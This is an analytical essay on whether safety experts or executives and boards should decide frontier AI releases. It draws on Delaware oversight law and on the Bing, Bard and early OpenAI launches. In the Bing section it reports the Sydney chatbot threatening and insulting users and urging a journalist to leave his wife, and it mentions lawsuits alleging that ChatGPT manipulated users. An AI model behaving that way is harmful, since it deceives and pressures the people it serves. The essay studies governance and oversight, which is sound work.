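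A company can get around part of this difficulty by giving authority over a question to whoever has shown they can answer it. Ruiz doesn't need to be called an expert in general to judge whether 6 of 200 disguised requests succeeded. But this works only for questions whose answers can be checked, so the problem of rare disasters remains.

### What summaries leave out

Suppose Ruiz reports that Tarn's model complied with 3% of disguised requests. She found all 6 cases in the last hour of testing, after a colleague showed her a new trick, and she expects to find many more. If the summary gives only the percentage, the chief executive will probably assume the rate is stable.

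Companies' own procedures compress much of the technical evidence before it reaches leadership. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the technical team sent the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) regular reports containing "a summary of the latest evidence", and the SAG then advised leadership. Amazon told its evaluators to report to senior leadership any result above its threshold for critical capabilities. Its launch process also reviewed the other results, but the procedure did not tell evaluators to report results just below the threshold directly to senior leadership. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes these rules, scored Amazon at 10% on whether it had designated people to advise and challenge management on risk, and found no clear mention of such a role.

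But a company could fix this without giving experts any more power. Ruiz could attend the meeting, bring her notes and explain what worries her. Making her the decision-maker wouldn't get rid of summaries either, because she would then depend on other people's accounts of customers, law and finance. The loss of information therefore doesn't seem to justify giving experts the whole decision.

The argument better supports a veto. An executive who can ignore Ruiz can also skip the meeting, and is most likely to do so in the week before a launch. If he needs her agreement, he has to find out why she objects.

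### Who has reason to launch

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that chief executives face pressure from shareholders, the pursuit of profit and the race they believe they are in. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills about the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the newest models would mean said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. These employees were anonymous and their fears were about future choices, so their statements are weak evidence of how executives decide.

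Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure and can't cancel about 80% of that, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams. The article argued that this financial pressure would make it hard for the company to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommended it.

But researchers have reasons to want a launch too. An evaluator who holds shares gains when the company does, and people generally want others to use what they have spent years building. That attachment can bias researchers even without a financial stake. Bengio says he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and for a long time played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

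Safety specialists may also be biased toward delay, because people will remember an evaluator who cleared a model that caused a disaster, while few will learn of one who needlessly delayed a useful medical tool. Executives sometimes give up a launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. On average, executives probably still have stronger reasons to launch than technical experts do, but the gap is smaller for a researcher with a large shareholding.

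A company can reduce an evaluator's conflict of interest more easily than a chief executive's. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that the pay and promotion of the person who challenges a decision shouldn't depend on the decision going ahead, and that anyone who says no should be protected. Tarn could pay Ruiz a fixed salary with no shares, but it could hardly stop its chief executive from caring about sales.

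Some critics think that letting a company's own experts decide only moves the decision between people with the same employer. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its choice but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects to companies alone assessing the risks of their products and deciding how much risk society should accept. If conflicts of interest are the main reason to distrust executives, they are also a reason to include some outside experts.

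### A veto or the whole decision

Experts have a strong claim to authority on what a model did in testing, how far to trust the result, and whether the safeguards stopped the attacks tried against them. They have a weaker claim on how often people will misuse the model, and no special claim on how much harm is acceptable. Someone with full control of a release has to answer all of these questions, whereas someone with only a veto can limit its use to the questions they understand.

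A veto also adds a second check, whereas handing over the decision only replaces one decider with another. Suppose each reviewer clears 20% of dangerous models and stops 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. These figures are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Who must agree to a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One decider, expert or executive | 20% | 10% |
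| An executive and one expert with a veto | 4% | 19% |
| Four groups, each with a veto | 0.16% | 34% |

One veto cuts dangerous releases by four-fifths but nearly doubles the number of safe models stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a disaster is than a delay. Four vetoes, as Mowshowitz proposed, would stop about a third of safe models.

The real benefit would be smaller, because the reviewers' mistakes aren't independent. If leadership, the SAG and the board all rely on the same team's report, a flaw the team missed will probably get past all of them. An executive may also look less carefully when someone else can catch the error. The most useful second reviewer is one who sees the raw evidence or has run different tests.

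A reader who replied to Akash raised another difficulty, which is that a veto affects who gets the job. Leadership may be happy to appoint an independent adviser, but choose someone more accommodating if that person can stop a launch. The reader would prefer an adviser who spots problems, even if they have to persuade others to act, over a veto holder who misses them. This is a serious objection to any veto whose holder the chief executive picks. It applies at least as strongly to giving that person full control, since leadership would have even more reason to choose someone compliant. It would help if the board appointed the person for a fixed term.

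A veto over public release would also let the company keep using the model internally. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Akash's version of the veto covered development as well as deployment, which would let an expert intervene before the model is finished.

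The case for expert authority is therefore strongest for a veto on limited grounds. Ruiz could stop Thursday's launch because the safeguards failed or because she no longer trusts a test that the safety claim depends on, but not because she thinks the benefits to customers are too small. She would give her reasons in writing. It will sometimes be hard to tell which grounds are allowed, since her standard for a failed safeguard already contains a value judgement, but she and Tarn's leadership can agree on that standard before she runs the tests.

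## The argument that executives and boards should decide

Even if experts could stop a launch on limited grounds, leadership would still make most of the release decision. The case for giving leadership that power has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A release trades safety against revenue, competition, users' benefits and national strategy.
2. No specialist is competent across all of these.
3. One identifiable person should answer for the result.
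4. Executives and boards answer to people who can punish them.
5. So executives should decide, with a board above them.

Corporate law rests on a similar idea. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts the business of every corporation under the direction of a board. Delaware law governs many companies headquartered in California, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Directors don't have to be specialists. In the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) quoted an earlier judge's explanation that a large company could not run efficiently if its directors had to know every part of it in detail.

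### Staying at the frontier as a strategic judgement

A release decision can involve more than a model's test results, as Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier shows. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, used to imply that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. As Williams and Freund summarise the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic slowed down to add safeguards and the others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

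Testing Anthropic's models can't show whether a three-month pause would make the company lose its position, whether its rivals are less careful, or whether its own presence in the race makes them go faster. Someone has to judge. A safety researcher may know better than the chief executive whether useful research needs the newest model or could use last year's, but the other questions concern competitors, customers and governments, which executives deal with all the time.

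The conclusion also suits the company, and it could justify almost any release, because a rival is nearly always close behind. Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real and largely agree with Anthropic's justification. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that a company that believes its own argument should push harder for regulation.

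Strategy can also distort the technical findings. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. The policy also let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Williams and Freund point out that using this exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate its model's marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other available models already pose. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the risk report if a decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk.

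The first premise therefore seems right. The second is also true, but it applies to chief executives as well as specialists. A chief executive depends on lawyers to explain liability, on sales staff to forecast revenue and on evaluators to describe the model. Ruiz, Tarn's lead evaluator, could ask the same people for advice. The executive's main advantage is practice, since he makes tradeoffs between departments every week and has the authority to act on them. That experience probably helps with decisions about pricing or a delayed product, but it is less clear that it helps with rare disasters, where executives get as little feedback on their judgement as experts do.

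### Accountable to whom, for what and with what sanction

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. Several people and institutions can hold a company or its leaders accountable.

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The board | Any decision, including a lawful one that turns out badly | Dismissal |
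| Directors | Stockholders | Any decision | Removal, usually by majority vote |
| Directors and officers | A court, often in a suit that stockholders bring on the company's behalf | Breach of their duties to the company | Damages |
| The company | People it injures | Harm for which the law makes it liable | Damages |
| The company | Regulators | Breaking a particular rule | Fines or orders |

A chief executive who releases a model lawfully but recklessly is accountable mainly to the board, which is accountable mainly to the stockholders. Neither group is sure to object to a profitable risk. A founder who controls the votes also chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

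Personal loyalty can weaken a board's supervision too. In *Marchand*, a stockholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell wanted the company to sue its chief executive, Paul Kruse. Such a claim belongs to the company, so its directors normally decide whether to bring it. One director, W.J. Rankin, had started as an assistant to Kruse's father in 1981 and risen to chief financial officer, and the Kruse family had led a campaign that got a college building named after Rankin. He had once voted against Kruse on whether one person should be both chief executive and chairman. The court still found reason to doubt his impartiality, because suing someone is a much bigger step than voting against them.

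The third premise, that one identifiable person should answer for the result, has some force. If a dozen people share a decision, each can blame the others. But when OpenAI launched Astra, it did not say who had approved the release. Its board presumably knew, while outsiders could hold only the company to account.

The premise also doesn't favour executives over experts. Ruiz is just as identifiable as Tarn's chief executive, and Tarn could dismiss her for a bad decision. A 2023 ruling involving McDonald's extended the duty of oversight from directors to officers within their own areas of responsibility, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026). A company might therefore give its head of safety a legal duty to match her authority by making her an officer, although Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this extension as still debated. Whoever decides should be accountable,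 but a company can create some of that accountability after choosing who decides. Executives and directors do have the advantage that courts and stockholders already have established ways of holding them to account.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware courts mostly leave business decisions to boards. *The Delaware Way*, an account on the state's website, explains that under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out to be unwise, so long as most of them had no conflict of interest. Directors have to consider the relevant information and review it critically. But courts usually hold that directors took too little care only if they were grossly negligent, and even then a company's charter can free them from paying damages. A charter can't free them from paying damages for disloyalty,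 which includes acting in bad faith.

*The Delaware Way* justifies this leniency by arguing that rational stockholders would not want directors to avoid good risks for fear of a lawsuit. That makes sense when the people who could lose from a risk also hope to profit from it, as stockholders do. They can spread their money over fifty companies, so that one failure hardly matters. But releasing a model can harm people who never invested in the company, such as a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack.

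Directors may also rely on experts. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on a report from an employee or outside adviser. They must reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's competence, and the person must have been chosen with reasonable care. If Ruiz tells Tarn's board that the safeguards held, and the directors have good reason to believe her, the law protects them even if she was wrong. They would have a weaker claim to protection if they relied on her forecast of how many criminals will use the model, because that may be outside her competence.

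Section 141(e) doesn't oblige directors to follow an expert's advice. If they reject Ruiz's warning, they can't claim to have relied on it, and must defend the decision as their own informed judgement. The section protects directors and members of board committees, but doesn't mention a chief executive who approves a release as an officer.

### The duty to find out about central risks

Courts are less forgiving of directors who do not try to learn what is going wrong. In the leading case, *Caremark* (1996), stockholders sued the directors of a health-care company after employees broke the law. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure important information reaches them, but that only a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable.

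In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors act in bad faith if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. The directors in that case won because the board had approved compliance procedures and received periodic reports, even though their bank had paid $50 million over employees' failures to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act.

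*Marchand* was a rare success for a stockholder at this stage of a lawsuit. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through Blue Bell's factories, and three people died in an outbreak in 2015. According to the complaint, inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, and management received ten positive listeria tests in 2014. None of them appear in the minutes of that year's board meetings, though the directors did hear that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In February 2015, Blue Bell began a limited recall, and the board discussed listeria for the first time two days later. The board left the response to management and in March passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

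The lower court had dismissed the claim against the directors. It noted that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside testing, and took the stockholder to be complaining only that these controls had failed. The Supreme Court disagreed. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss safety and did not require management to report on it, even though the company sold little except ice cream. The directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that government inspectors visited its factories. Strine answered that this showed only what management did, and that the directors themselves had to "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to monitor safety. The ruling let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether the allegations were true.

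In 2021, the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the D&O Diary, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Boeing* that even independent directors may be personally liable to stockholders for failing to oversee a company's core risks. The court was again ruling on whether the lawsuit could go ahead. Boeing's directors later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

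Legal commentators have begun to apply these cases to AI. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that directors already risk liability if their companies deploy self-improving AI. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can become one of the central risks for which a board needs its own reporting system. A company that sells little except access to frontier models resembles Blue Bell because a disaster involving the model would threaten the whole business. But the comparison is uncertain. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, Delaware courts have given no clear test of which risks are central enough to require such a system. Oxford Law Blogs notes that the courts have stressed the duty particularly in highly regulated industries, and frontier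 AI has far fewer rules than food or aviation.

Setting up a committee is not always enough to protect directors from liability. JD Supra's *Red Flags Everywhere!* describes a recent decision about the credit-reporting company TransUnion. Under that decision, directors who create a reporting system but don't follow up on what they learn may still be liable if they act in bad faith. Still, liability depends mainly on whether directors tried to stay informed. Strine cited a case in which a court dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors even though the company's actions had led to customers' injuries and deaths. The board had a system for reporting risk, and the stockholders essentially complained that it should have been better. An AI company's directors could similarly read every safety report, discuss it at length, approve a dangerous release and probably avoid liability.

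### Whom these duties protect

The duties described so far are owed to the company and its stockholders. Strine's opinion recounts the three deaths at Blue Bell, then turns to the losses at issue in the lawsuit: "Less consequentially, but nonetheless important for this litigation, stockholders also suffered losses". The Boeing stockholders likewise sued on Boeing's behalf, so the settlement compensated the company and not the families of the people who died. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. A board could fulfil this duty and still accept more risk than the public would, because outsiders bear much of the harm.

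One reply is that some AI companies, including Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business, are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The board can therefore withhold a profitable model for the public's sake without having to claim that this will eventually make stockholders richer.

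A Delaware court considered these duties in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was short of cash. A committee of independent directors had approved a rescue that let two lenders raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. When control of an ordinary company is sold, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have this duty, because it conflicts with their duty to balance interests. It dismissed the suit under a provision that protects any informed and disinterested decision, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it.

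This protects a board that withholds a model, but it also seems to protect one that releases it. The statute lets directors balance the interests of people at risk, but it gives those people no right to enforce the balance and explicitly imposes no duty to them on account of those interests. Only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing, which means holding $2 billion of stock at a private company worth $100 billion. At a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of stock can be enough. A director's own shares don't by themselves count as a conflict of interest. The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years, but has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

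Another objection is that these sanctions come after the harm. The stockholder sued Blue Bell's leaders in 2017, two years after the outbreak, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2019. The Boeing ruling came almost three years after the first crash. Late sanctions can still prevent harm if people fear them beforehand, which is the main argument for making AI companies liable to those they injure. If Tarn had to pay for every attack its model made possible, its chief executive would have a financial reason to consider the harm to outsiders.

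Liability works better for frequent, smaller harms that people can trace and a company can afford than it does for severe ones. A company worth $20 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the last $80 billion gives it no more reason to be careful. Victims would also have to show that the company's model, rather than a rival's or the attacker's own skill, made the difference. Even when the company pays, its leaders may lose far less than the victims, and companies commonly buy insurance for their directors against such claims.

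Executives also don't represent the public just because their decisions affect it. Tarn's chief executive hears from customers who want the new model, but probably not from the patients of a hospital that the model might help someone attack. He may have to think about national strategy, but voters didn't choose him to set it. Defenders of executive control can fairly reply that nobody elected Ruiz either, and that someone at the company has to decide until a government takes over the decision. That answers people who would give her the whole decision, but it doesn't show that the public has accepted the risk.

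The public can limit executives' choices through legislation. *The Delaware Way* is clear that directors may not make a company break the law for profit, so a law banning the release of models with certain capabilities would take that decision away from them. Where the law lets a company decide whether a risk is acceptable, it gives the public little influence over that decision.

### Why a generalist must still face the safety finding

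Even if a release needs someone who can weigh all these considerations, and an executive is the best person to do so, that doesn't entitle the executive to ignore what the experts found. Ruiz counted 6 successful attacks, and Tarn's standard allows 2. The chief executive knows things about customers and rivals that Ruiz doesn't, but none of them changes how many attacks succeeded.

He can still delay the launch or limit it. If he doubts her result, he could ask another evaluator to repeat the test. He could also accept the result and argue that the benefits of launching outweigh the danger, in which case he should write that down so the board can see which risk he accepted and why. But he shouldn't lower the estimate of the risk just because a rival is launching next week. The rival's launch may change how much harm Tarn's release adds, but someone would have to show that with evidence about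 the rival's model.

Delaware law similarly gives directors wide freedom to decide what to do about a danger, but much less freedom to avoid hearing about it. A board that reads Ruiz's report and launches anyway has probably met its legal duty. Tarn's board could add a stricter rule if it wants one.

For example, executives could help the board set the standard before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which result would delay the launch. They could argue then about revenue, competitors and the model's value to hospitals. If the chief executive later wanted to allow 6 successes instead of 2, he would have to ask the board to change the standard and explain his reasons in writing. Waiting for the board would sometimes delay a model that people urgently need, such as one that could help defenders during an attack, so the board would need a way to meet within hours. Directors under such pressure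 might approve whatever the chief executive asked for, but they would at least have seen Ruiz's result first.

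## Chatbots launched in 2022 and 2023 despite internal warnings

In early 2023, Microsoft and Google each launched a chatbot that some of their staff had warned about. Investigations by the New York Times and Bloomberg that April described the warnings, and both relied heavily on unnamed employees. Evidence about OpenAI came later, partly under oath, in a lawsuit by its co-founder Elon Musk that went to trial in 2026.

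### ChatGPT and an uninformed board

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance and that it learned of the launch from Twitter. Her complaint was about what directors knew, not about an overruled safety review, and no such review of ChatGPT has come to light.

The complaint still matters to anyone who wants executives to make release decisions under a board's oversight, because directors can't oversee a launch they haven't heard about. OpenAI may have thought ChatGPT was too minor to report, since it called the product a research preview and developers could already use similar models. But whoever decides which launches are minor also controls what the board can supervise, and if OpenAI did consider ChatGPT minor, it badly underestimated the product.

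Bret Taylor, who now chairs OpenAI's board, responded to Toner's interview by citing an outside review, which found that the directors did not dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 over product safety concerns. That finding did not address whether the directors had known about ChatGPT before its launch.

### Bing and the Sydney conversations

Microsoft employees began writing down their worries around May 2022, well before ChatGPT appeared, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation. Ethicists and other staff warned that the technology behind a planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, make people think less critically and undermine the shared facts that society depends on. Some argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that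 sometimes got facts wrong. Ethics experts working on the project also wanted to know what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems, but three people involved said they never got an answer.

These predictions were about a kind of product, and were made months before Microsoft had a finished one to test. Microsoft got more direct evidence in November 2022, when it tested the chatbot on users in India and some complained about its behaviour, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Semafor reported that the company did not at first disclose the test or what it had learned from it. Nobody has shown whether the complaints reached the executives who approved the wider launch.

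Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had decided over the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, and he pushed every product team to adopt it. Sam Schillace, a technology executive, stated the commercial reasoning most plainly in an internal email in March 2023, after Microsoft had launched the chatbot. He called it an "absolutely fatal error in this moment" to worry about things the company could fix later. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that the difference was sometimes a matter of weeks. The email is good evidence of the mood at the company but, because he sent it after the launch, only weak evidence of why Nadella went ahead.

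Microsoft unveiled the chatbot as part of its Bing search engine in February 2023. The launch demonstration included wrong figures from the clothing company Gap's earnings report (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). Members of the public soon got nonsensical answers and conspiracy theories from it, according to MIT Technology Review (2023).

Microsoft's chatbot tended to behave most strangely late in long conversations. It sometimes revealed its code name, Sydney, and it made threats, insulted users and insisted that the year was 2022, according to O'Reilly's *Sydney and the Bard*. It compared an Associated Press journalist to Hitler and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five turns, which helped.

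In October 2022, Microsoft moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings. After the launch, they recorded further concerns that people could come to depend on the chatbot, believe its false answers or take it for a human. Microsoft laid off the rest of the ethics team in mid-March 2023.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that six years of work on AI and ethics had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully", that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that key people did have access to the training data. She added that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate, and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Five current and former employees said Microsoft had not consistently enforced or followed the guidelines that Crampton's office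 wrote.

### Bard and the edited risk assessment

Three people with knowledge of the process told the Times that Google had held back a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 because it thought the system was too risky. ChatGPT made the company more willing to take risks. Senior leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a syndicated copy of the Bloomberg investigation.

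That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scored its products on how ready they were for release, and Gennai suggested accepting lower scores in some areas. Engineers would still have to reach 100% on child safety, but she said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

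Leadership can reasonably set such standards in advance. But Google was lowering this one because a rival had launched, and that launch did not make biased answers less harmful.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, also met the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council, which included research and safety leaders. He told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai told her staff that Walker had said "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." She added that some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

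Staff who tried Bard before its release raised objections, but they had no role in approving it. One wrote in an internal group in February that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

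The most important objection came from two of Gennai's reviewers, who assessed Google's AI products. In March they submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release because they believed Bard was not ready, despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

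Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

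Both sides agree that the reviewers wrote an evaluation and that Gennai changed it before others relied on it. In her published replies, she explains why a recommendation did not belong in the document and does not deny that she removed one. The two sides disagree about whether her other changes made Bard look safer or more dangerous.

If her account is right, Google gave its reviewers less power than an adviser normally has, because they could describe dangers but not recommend a delay. Ruiz, the evaluator at Tarn, could at least write a memo asking her chief executive to wait. Google's senior leaders may have learned of the reviewers' advice some other way, but neither investigation established that they did. Leaders who read "do not launch" and disagreed would have accepted a risk, while leaders who never saw it may have thought their specialists were content.

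Google opened Bard to some users on March 21. As a precaution, it limited how long people could use the chatbot and kept it on a separate site from its search engine, according to Fortune (2023). Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the objections may have had some effect even though they did not stop the launch.

Reviewers also had reasons to keep quiet. In 2020 Google blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive language. Both soon left in a bitter dispute. Gebru had criticised the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account. Staff who stayed told Bloomberg they wondered how to do the work without risking their jobs. Two employees said product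 ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary, except for cloud products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more formal check than Google's. According to Microsoft's 2023 account of its safety practices, the two companies together defined capability thresholds. Their joint Deployment Safety Board had to review any model that crossed a threshold before it was first released or added to another product. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and used them for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI launched publicly in March 2023.

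It is less clear how much power Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had. According to Slashdot, an employee familiar with the company's process said in 2024 that the board had to approve a model before anyone published it. Microsoft had just taken down a model that its researchers in Beijing had published without the required safety check. The approval requirement sounds like a veto, but the account comes from one unnamed person, who was describing Microsoft's rules after the events in dispute.

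In one disputed case, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, months before the model's public launch. This was probably the same trial that drew complaints about Sydney, since Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4. If so, the board missed its chance to examine the model before the public used it.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, and Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified about the episode in Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Windows Central had earlier reported that he attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

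The complaint about the India test is that experts never got to review it. Nobody has produced an expert warning from before the test that Microsoft ignored. Microsoft ran the test, so it bears some of the responsibility, and the charge against Altman is mainly that he did not inform the directors.

The other dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Some coverage of the trial treated the two episodes as one, although they happened about a year apart. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

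Murati testified that she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and then made sure that the model got its review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, but Murati, the best witness for Musk's side, contradicts him on that point. If Murati is right, an executive tried to avoid the review and failed because another senior person looked into his explanation.

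Before the independent directors dismissed Altman, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent them a 52-page memo that included screenshots about a disagreement between Altman and Kwon over GPT-4 Turbo and the board. But Sutskever conceded in his October 2025 deposition that the screenshots came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about them. The memo therefore adds little to Murati's testimony, because both rely on her as the source.

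Murati also complained about Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quoted her concern that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She described her criticism as entirely about management. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. The setting calls for some care because Musk owns a competing AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI called the suit an attempt to undermine a competitor.

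The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman told Murati the truth about the lawyers' advice.

### How strong the evidence is

The claims that critics most often repeat are not always the ones with the best support.

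| Claim | Support | Reply | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's directors had no notice of ChatGPT | A named director, in public | The board's chair answered a different point | Strong |
| Microsoft staff warned of harms in writing | Internal documents, as journalists described them | Microsoft says it worked carefully | Strong that they warned; weak on who read it |
| Two reviewers advised Google to block Bard | Unnamed people; Gennai confirms there was an evaluation | Reviewers were not supposed to make recommendations | Fairly strong |
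| Gennai made Bard's risks look smaller | Unnamed people | She says she added risks | Unresolved |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval | Press reports; named witnesses at trial | OpenAI's counsel disputed the allegations | Fairly strong |
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | One direct witness, under oath | OpenAI called the suit an attack by a competitor | Fairly strong |
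| OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review | Musk's lawyer | Murati testified that she made sure of a review | Weak |

Google could largely settle the argument over Bard by publishing the versions of the evaluation from before and after Gennai's edits. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, and the Times to 15 people across Google and Microsoft. Some of these people may be the same, so the two accounts support each other less than they seem to.

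GPT-4's public launch doesn't belong in the table, although critics sometimes cite it. Outside experts raised concerns, but these were not an internal recommendation that OpenAI overruled. OpenAI had paid the experts to look for problems, and each spent between 10 and 40 hours with the model. Several later told the Financial Times (2023) that they worried about plug-ins, which connect the model to outside sources of information. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, thought GPT-4 could become very powerful with access to the internet. OpenAI replied that it had tested plug-ins before launching them.

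### Whether the predicted harms occurred

Staff at both companies predicted that the chatbots would give false answers, and false answers appeared at once. Before Bard was available, a factual error in an advertisement for it wiped $100 billion off Google's market value, according to MIT Technology Review. Investors punished Google for the weakness that had worried its reviewers, which suggests that caution and commercial interest were less opposed than Google's leaders thought.

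The more dramatic fears about Bard are harder to check. Neither newspaper reported that Bard's advice had led to a plane crash or diving injury, but both published within weeks of the launch. In an article carried by Fortune (2023), an Associated Press reporter who tested Bard that March saw none of the disturbing behaviour that had appeared in Bing. This is modest evidence for the claim by some Google employees that Bard was safer than its competitors.

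Gennai's team had also warned that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them. OpenAI now faces lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT manipulated users and contributed to suicides, according to TechCrunch's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*. The lawsuits suggest that the reviewers had identified a real kind of danger when many people would have found it far-fetched, but they concern another company's product and don't show that launching Bard was a mistake.

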